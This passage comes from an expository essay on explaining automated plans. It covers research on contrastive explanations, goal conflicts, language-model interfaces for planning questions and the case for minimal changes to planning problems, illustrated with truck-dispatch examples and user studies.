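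The search can also be slow. It found an explanation for the delivery in about 20 seconds, but took almost three hours on a rover problem that a constraint had made unsolvable.

In a 2026 study, Krarup and colleagues asked 20 people to explain in their own words why a constraint made a plan worse or impossible. Each person answered two questions about each of four problems, which gave 160 explanations. Of these, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described how the plans differed. The researchers could match 151 explanations to changes of the kind their method uses. That high number isn't surprising, since mentioning almost any condition, duration or limit in the problem would count as a match. Only 71 of the 151 relied on a single change, so the study didn't confirm that people usually give just one reason.

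The explanations contained 265 such changes, and 159 of them (60%) removed the cost difference completely. Krarup and colleagues report that 127 of those 159 (79.9%) also left the original plan's cost unchanged. This figure is less certain, because the entries in their table give 144 (91%) and some of those entries are doubtful. For example, the table lists removing driving time as a change that leaves the original plan's cost unchanged, but it would make that plan faster too.

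In *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) used the study's results to speed up the search. They stopped testing the same changes in different orders and stopped adding changes to a set that was already sufficient. With those improvements in place, trying changes that keep the original plan's actions mostly the same cut the average time to a first explanation from 323 to 218 seconds. That is still a long wait in a conversation, and solving the changed planning problems takes up most of it.

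### A delay or a missed deadline

The dispatcher could be told that keeping t2 in reserve raises the makespan from 62 to 104, or that it means giving up a goal, because one of the packages will miss its deadline. Both answers could describe the same plan, but they require different information and can be wrong in different ways.

Explaining how much a preference worsens a plan requires a metric that measures something the user cares about. The answer also depends on how good the planner's plans are. No plan that keeps t2 at A can finish before 80, so keeping the truck in reserve delays completion by at least 18 time units compared with the original plan. The planner's figure of 42 may therefore be too high.

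Goal conflicts don't require the user to weight their preferences, which people often find hard, but they do require a list of preferences and some limit that makes them compete. If the packages could arrive at any time, t1 could deliver both and there would be no conflict to report, even though the dispatcher might mind the delay. In a conflict, missing a deadline by one time unit also counts the same as missing it by 42. And the system has to prove that no suitable plan exists before it can report a conflict, whereas it can report a cost difference as soon as it has two plans.

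Conflicts are therefore most useful when there is clearly too much to do, as on the Mars rovers, where scientists cared about which observations they would lose. If everything will fit and only the total time is in question, the difference in makespan is probably more informative. The dispatcher could use both, first to learn that one package must be late and then to learn how late.

### Asking in ordinary language

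To work with goal conflicts, users have to state their preferences formally, which most can't do. Fouilhé and colleagues use language models as an interface between users and Eifler's kind of explanation, but leave the planning and the search for conflicts to conventional algorithms.

| Component | What it does | Type of program |
|---|---|---|
| Question suggester | Proposes one to three questions | Language model |
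| Question translator | Identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns | Language model |
| Goal translator | Turns a new wish into a logical formula | Language model |
| Planner | Finds a plan for the goals the user insists on | Planning algorithm |
| Explanation component | Computes the conflicts and ways to resolve them | Planning algorithm |
| Explanation translator | Puts the result into prose and answers follow-up questions | Language model |

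The system handles six types of question, which came from an interview with future users at a manufacturing company. If no plan exists, users can ask why, or how to make the problem solvable. If a plan exists, they can ask why it doesn't achieve a goal, what would happen if they insisted on that goal, whether the goal is possible, and how to achieve it.

Answers to the "how" questions use minimal correction sets, which are groups of goals that the user could drop to make the rest achievable, with no unnecessary members. Suppose goal a conflicts with b, and also with c. The user can drop either a alone or both b and c. With only a list of conflicts, the user would have to work out these options, which is difficult when many conflicts overlap.

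In one of their examples, a parent's plan includes taking the children to a sports match, and the parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" The question translator classes this as a "how" question about the dinner goal. The explanation component finds that the plan would have to drop the match, and the explanation translator turns this into a reply that the parent would need to cancel it. If a question mentions a preference that isn't yet in the planning problem, the goal translator first writes it as an LTLf formula. The language models don't decide which goals conflict, so the answer to a correctly translated question is computed rather than guessed.

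Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on 131 people recruited through Prolific. Participants planned a family's afternoon from 19 possible activities, with 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets. Each activity was worth one to three points, and participants had 15 minutes to find an achievable set with the highest total, which was 27. They could earn a bonus of up to £5 for getting close to that total. One group used the language-model interface, and the other chose questions from a menu and received template-based answers.

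| | Language models | Menu and templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average best score | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum of 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Average time (minutes) | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, so conversation did not measurably improve people's choices. But the language-model group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. Both groups received goal conflicts, which Eifler's study had already found to produce better trade-offs than no explanation.

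Within the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33). Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the interface helps those who engage with it. It could equally mean that more motivated people both ask more and try harder. The lower number of questions also understates how much explanation people requested, because one question could cover many goals. The 11.4 questions led to an average of 41.7 requests to the explanation component.

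### What translation can get wrong

The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, and the question translator had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. Most of the other nine errors were unnecessary requests for clarification or new questions treated as follow-ups. Treating a new question as a follow-up is more worrying, because the explanation translator then replies without a new computation, and its answer may sound as authoritative as a computed one.

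The 91% figure may be too high for questions that users write themselves. People picked 61.7% of their questions from the system's own suggestions, which are presumably easier for it to interpret. But all the language-model components ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

Participants in the study couldn't add preferences of their own, which is the step that matters most for a missing preference. The researchers switched off the goal translator so that everyone would face the same problem. They also didn't measure whether the explanation translator's summaries were correct. With hundreds of conflicts, a summary has to leave some out, so a user could easily resolve the ones it mentions and still have no plan.

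A mistake in the goal translator could be hard to notice because every later step would work properly. For example, if the dispatcher writes "keep t2 in reserve", the language model might produce a formula that only requires t2 to be at A at the end. Both trucks can then meet the deadlines of 62, and t2 can drive back afterwards. The planner would correctly report that the formula can be satisfied without missing a deadline, even though keeping t2 in reserve as the dispatcher intended would mean missing one.

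Eifler explores having users rate example plans as good or bad, so that the system learns a formula from the ratings and users don't have to write one. So far the ratings have come from simulated users. Fouilhé and colleagues' interface instead restates each request in ordinary words so that the user can correct it. This helps only if the restatement makes the difference clear, and "t2 is at A at the end of the plan" might look fine to a busy dispatcher. The plan shows t2 leaving for B at time 20, so it would be harder to misread, but participants in the study saw only lists of achieved and unachieved goals.

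## The case for changing the original problem as little as possible

A modeller who adds a missing preference to a planning problem could revise the rest of it at the same time. Researchers usually advise against this. Krarup and colleagues accept that explanations may uncover goals or preferences that nobody modelled, but they assume that people still want to do "minimal damage" to the original problem. The reasons for this assumption are scattered across the literature. Put together, the argument goes like this:

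1. The original problem is mostly right, and people may have verified it.
2. Comparing two plans explains something only if the plans differ because of the user's question.
3. The existing problem and plan reflect wishes that nobody wrote down, and a large change could override them.
4. People find smaller explanations easier to grasp.
5. Therefore, among the changes that answer the question, the smallest is best.

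The "smallest" change can mean different things. Verification is a reason to make few changes to the problem. Clean comparisons and unwritten wishes are mainly reasons to keep the new plan close to the old one, and ease of understanding is a reason to keep the explanation short. Together, these reasons support the smallest change only if one change is smallest in all three respects.

### Trusting the original problem

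Krarup and colleagues prefer small changes because they take the original problem to be the most accurate description of the environment available. Suppose a plan uses an electric truck, and the user asks why it doesn't use a petrol truck, which would produce more emissions. One answer is that the petrol truck would do just as well if it emitted no more than the electric one. Another is that the trucks would be equally good if nobody had to drive anywhere. Krarup and colleagues consider the second answer less satisfying because it removes something essential to the problem. But both answers change one thing, so counting changes wouldn't distinguish between them.

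A more practical reason is that people trust the model they have verified. Cashmore and colleagues gave this reason for checking alternative plans against the original problem.

The obvious objection is that a model that omits one preference may omit several, so finding one gap is a reason to look for others. In a made-up example, half of all modellers consult the users and omit 10% of their preferences, while the other half consult nobody and omit 50%. Before any check, the chance that a particular preference is missing is 30%. If the first one checked is missing, the chance that the modeller consulted nobody rises from 50% to 83%, and the chance that the next preference is also missing rises to 43%.

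A defender of minimal change can reply that these gaps don't cast doubt on the roads, the loading times or the rules about drivers. That seems right, but while engineers can check a driving time with a stopwatch, they can't check in the same way whether the goals and metric include everything the dispatcher cares about. An accurate description of the environment can leave out most of those concerns. Trust in the original problem is therefore a good reason to keep its actions and initial state, but a much weaker reason to keep its goals and metric.

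Cashmore and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a correct model with no uncertainty, and that this isn't always realistic. For other cases, they point to model reconciliation.

### Differences that come from the question

A comparison between plans, like an experiment, is easier to interpret when the modeller changes only one thing. If the modeller keeps t2 at A and also shortens the loading times, the dispatcher can't tell how much of the change in makespan comes from keeping t2 at A.

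But the plan can change even when the problem doesn't. Cashmore and colleagues note that the plan for a restricted problem can differ from the original plan in ways unrelated to the question. In the delivery with two trucks and two packages, the packages can swap trucks without affecting the makespan of 62. Two planners could therefore return different plans for the same problem, and a user who compared them would find six of the eight actions changed for no reason.

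One remedy is to have the planner choose, among equally good plans, the one closest to the original. Krarup and colleagues use a simple measure of closeness to guide their search for explanations. For plans π and π′, the distance is

|π ∖ π′| + |π′ ∖ π|,

the number of actions that are in one plan but not the other. The measure ignores the order of the actions, so two plans that make the same deliveries in opposite orders have a distance of zero. Another remedy is to report only what holds for every possible plan, as Eifler's goal conflicts do.

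The analogy with an experiment also doesn't fully support the conclusion. It gives a reason to leave out edits that the answer doesn't need, but not to prefer an answer with one necessary edit to an answer with two. Krarup and colleagues write that minimal sets of changes are "always preferable", but their proof compares a set only with larger sets that contain it. If a set of changes already makes the two plans cost the same, adding another change can't bring the original plan's cost any closer to what it was before. The proof doesn't cover two sets that have nothing in common.

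Krarup and colleagues' 2024 method nevertheless ranks explanations first by the number of changes, then by how much each explanation alters the original plan's cost. A single change that makes all driving instantaneous would therefore rank above two modest changes to a weight limit and a delivery window.

### Twenty customers and two trucks

An existing plan can reflect preferences that nobody wrote down, which is why MAPGEN stayed close to a reference schedule. Protecting those preferences can require a large change to the problem, as another made-up example shows.

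Truck t1 serves ten customers in the north and t2 serves ten in the south. The trucks are identical in the model, both rounds take equally long, and the planner minimizes makespan. The dispatcher asks why t1 doesn't serve customer 20, in the south. The smallest change to the planning problem is to add one requirement, "t1 serves customer 20". In the best plan for the new problem, the trucks swap rounds. The makespan stays the same, but every customer gets a different truck.

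If the dispatcher wants to move only customer 20, the modeller has to add 19 more requirements to keep the other customers with their current trucks. Truck t1 then has to detour south, and the plan takes longer.

| Alternative plan | Requirements added | Customers who change truck | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trucks exchange rounds | 1 | 20 | Unchanged |
| Only customer 20 changes truck | 20 | 1 | Longer |

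A modeller could write the 19 extra requirements as a single rule, so the exact count depends on the wording, as with other measures of change. Even then, the plan that changes less needs two additions instead of one.

Which plan is better depends on facts that aren't in the model. If the customers know their drivers, exchanging the rounds upsets all of them, but if nobody cares who drives, the exchange is better because it lets t1 serve customer 20 without increasing the makespan. A measure based on plan cost can't detect the disruption, because the makespan stays the same. Krarup and colleagues mostly use cost to measure how much a change disrupts a plan, but they suggest that comparing the plans' actions may work better.

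Staying close to the old plan isn't always right either. If a dispatcher has adjusted the plan for weeks, it probably reflects many preferences that nobody wrote down. But a plan the planner has just produced reflects only the preferences in the problem, and protecting it may just preserve whatever the planner happened to find first.

Parts of the problem itself can also reflect preferences that nobody wrote down. In the warehouse, a robot needs free hands to set up a shelf. That rule could describe a physical limit, or it could be a safety precaution written as a precondition. PDDL records the rule without the reason for it. A modeller should find out why the rule is there before deleting it to allow the user's plan, even though the deletion is only a single edit.

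### When several changes are equally small

Minimal change often leaves more than one answer. In their 2024 experiments, Krarup and colleagues looked for the best explanations of a difference between plans in six test problems. Each problem had at least two explanations that tied for best on their measures, and one had 12.

Missing goals can tie in the same way. A dispatcher who chooses the plan in which d1 delivers both packages with t1 may want to keep t2 in reserve, leave a driver free or keep the packages together. If a third truck arrives but no third driver, these goals lead to different plans. For example, the planner could send out t1 and t3 with one package each, which would keep t2 in reserve but leave no driver free and separate the packages.

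A tie can still be useful, because it shows what to ask the user. The planner could describe the day with the third truck, and the user could say whether that plan would be acceptable. This is a sensible way to use minimal change, but the size of the change only narrows down the candidates for the missing goal, and it is the user's answer that identifies it.

### Constraints that fit only today's problem

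Suppose the dispatcher keeps truck t2 at A by objecting to its four possible departures one at a time, and the planner forbids each of them. When a new driver, d3, starts on Monday, t2 can leave A in two more ways, and neither is forbidden.

Each constraint was the smallest change that answered the dispatcher's latest objection. Together they are longer than the single requirement "t2 never leaves A, whoever drives", which would still work on Monday. But that requirement also fails on a day when t2 is in the workshop and t1 and t3 are available. The dispatcher probably wants some working truck to stay at the depot, whichever one it is. A planner that makes the smallest change after each objection never finds that rule, because it never looks for what the objections have in common.

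This is the failure to generalize that Krarup and colleagues warn about. They also note that users may accept a plan even when the restricted problem doesn't match what they have in mind. But they say they aim only to settle the planning problem under consideration. The constraints are good enough for that purpose, and a user who needs a plan this afternoon may not want to discuss general rules. Problems arise when someone saves the constraints and treats them as a record of the user's preferences.

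### Whether people prefer small explanations

The claim about human understanding is the easiest to test. There is reasonable evidence that people like answers that leave out irrelevant material. *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies software agents that act on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the full answer has six parts, including that Ann isn't in her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If they ask why it didn't borrow a colleague's card instead, the answer has only two parts: the agent had its own card and prefers to use it.

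Winikoff found some evidence that study participants preferred the contrastive answers and felt they understood the system better with them. In some situations, a full explanation was worse than none. These results favour short answers, but Winikoff's method shortens answers by leaving out reasons that are irrelevant to the user's alternative. It doesn't look for the smallest possible set of reasons.

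People don't necessarily keep their own explanations minimal. In a 2018 user study that shares the title *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues had participants play a rescue robot with an up-to-date map. The robot's teammate had an old map, and participants had to mark changes on it until it showed that the robot's route was correct and optimal. The 12 people who received only this instruction mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another 10 were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of them gave minimal explanations. The researchers point out that the maps didn't differ much and nobody was short of time, so the people who marked everything had little reason to be brief.

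In a second part of the study, 27 people judged whether a robot's route was optimal. They were usually right, whether the robot gave them every difference or only the smallest sufficient set. Small explanations therefore worked, but the study doesn't show that they worked better than full ones.

The kind of change matters as well as the number. Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation* that people preferred explanations about the effects of actions over other explanations that the algorithms treat as equivalent.

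The most direct evidence about plans comes from the study in which Krarup and colleagues asked 20 people why a constraint made a plan worse or impossible. The participants gave 71 explanations that relied on a single change, 43 that relied on two, 30 on three, and seven on four or five. Krarup and colleagues still recommend minimal explanations, on the grounds that a substantial share of people gave only one cause.

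The answers about the meat delivery suggest why people mention more than one fact. Participants had to explain why an unrefrigerated truck took longer than a refrigerated one. In 20 explanations, they mentioned the lack of refrigeration 12 times, the meat spoiling 11 times and the driving time 16 times. Removing any one of these would have made the two plans equally fast, so a minimal explanation would mention only one. But meat spoils on a long drive because the truck isn't refrigerated, and someone who hears only one of these facts has to work out the others.

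The study also can't show what people do when the model is wrong. Krarup and colleagues described each problem as if the participant had modelled it, then told participants to imagine adding a constraint. Participants had no reason to doubt the original problem or to want the constrained plan. If their explanations left the original plan unchanged, that may be because the task was designed as if that plan were correct. The study recorded how people explain, and Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not satisfy the people who receive them.

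### How people repair their own beliefs

People who find a contradiction in their own beliefs often change more than they have to. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave participants a general rule, such as "worried people find it difficult to concentrate", and a fact, such as "this person is worried". They then added information that contradicted what followed from the rule and the fact, and asked 62 people to explain the contradiction. In 83% of the explanations that the researchers could classify, people changed or rejected the rule and kept the fact.

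Vasileiou and colleagues call this non-minimal because a rule contains more information than a fact. If we just count statements, however, rejecting either one is a single change. The figure was similar in a second experiment, at 86%, but there the researchers gave participants explanations that described exceptions to the rule and told them the source was trustworthy, which made changing the rule the natural response.

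A third experiment, with 60 people, is more informative because it did count statements. The researchers replaced each general rule with four statements, each about a particular case. In the simplest problems, one change was enough to remove the contradiction, but people made 2.14 changes on average. In the most complex ones, two changes were enough, and people made 3.81. Across all the problems, 67% of the revisions were larger than necessary.

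These extra changes may well have been reasonable. If some worried people can concentrate because they cope well with stress, the same could be true in all four cases, and correcting only one would be odd. The participants seem to have repaired the general rule even though they were shown it as separate statements. The warehouse user is in the same position, because their knowledge about the new robots applies to every shelf. The experiments concerned everyday beliefs, so they are only indirect evidence about planning problems, but they count against the idea that people naturally look for the fewest changes.

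In other research on explanation, some studies have found that people prefer simple explanations and others that they prefer complex ones. Lim (2018) proposes that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains, and reports five studies that support this. If the same holds for plans, one cause may satisfy someone who asks about a single truck but seem inadequate to someone who asks why a whole day's schedule has changed.

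### When to make a small change and when to rebuild

Minimal change is a good default if people have checked the actions and the initial state, the user's request is specific, and the answer only has to apply to the current problem. A dispatcher who wants t2 at A this afternoon needs one added requirement and a new plan. If people have already worked on the old plan or made arrangements around it, the planner should also stay close to that plan, even though this means adding more to the problem. If several equally small changes would answer the question, the planner should ask the user before choosing one.

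The modeller should rebuild the goals, preferences and metric when users keep making the same kind of objection, or when the constraints refer to particular trucks and drivers and stop working when these change. The modeller can test today's constraints by applying them to last week's deliveries and showing the dispatcher the resulting plans. If the dispatcher rejects several of them, the constraints don't express the underlying preference. Rebuilding doesn't change the actions, so people don't have to verify them again.

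Changing the actions or the initial state requires evidence about the world, such as a new robot that can set up a shelf while holding a pallet. A user's wish for a different plan isn't enough. If the evidence reveals an isolated mistake, the modeller can correct it throughout the model and verify that part again. If checks keep revealing unrelated mistakes, there is little reason left to stay close to the original problem, and the modeller should rebuild it with the people who know the work.
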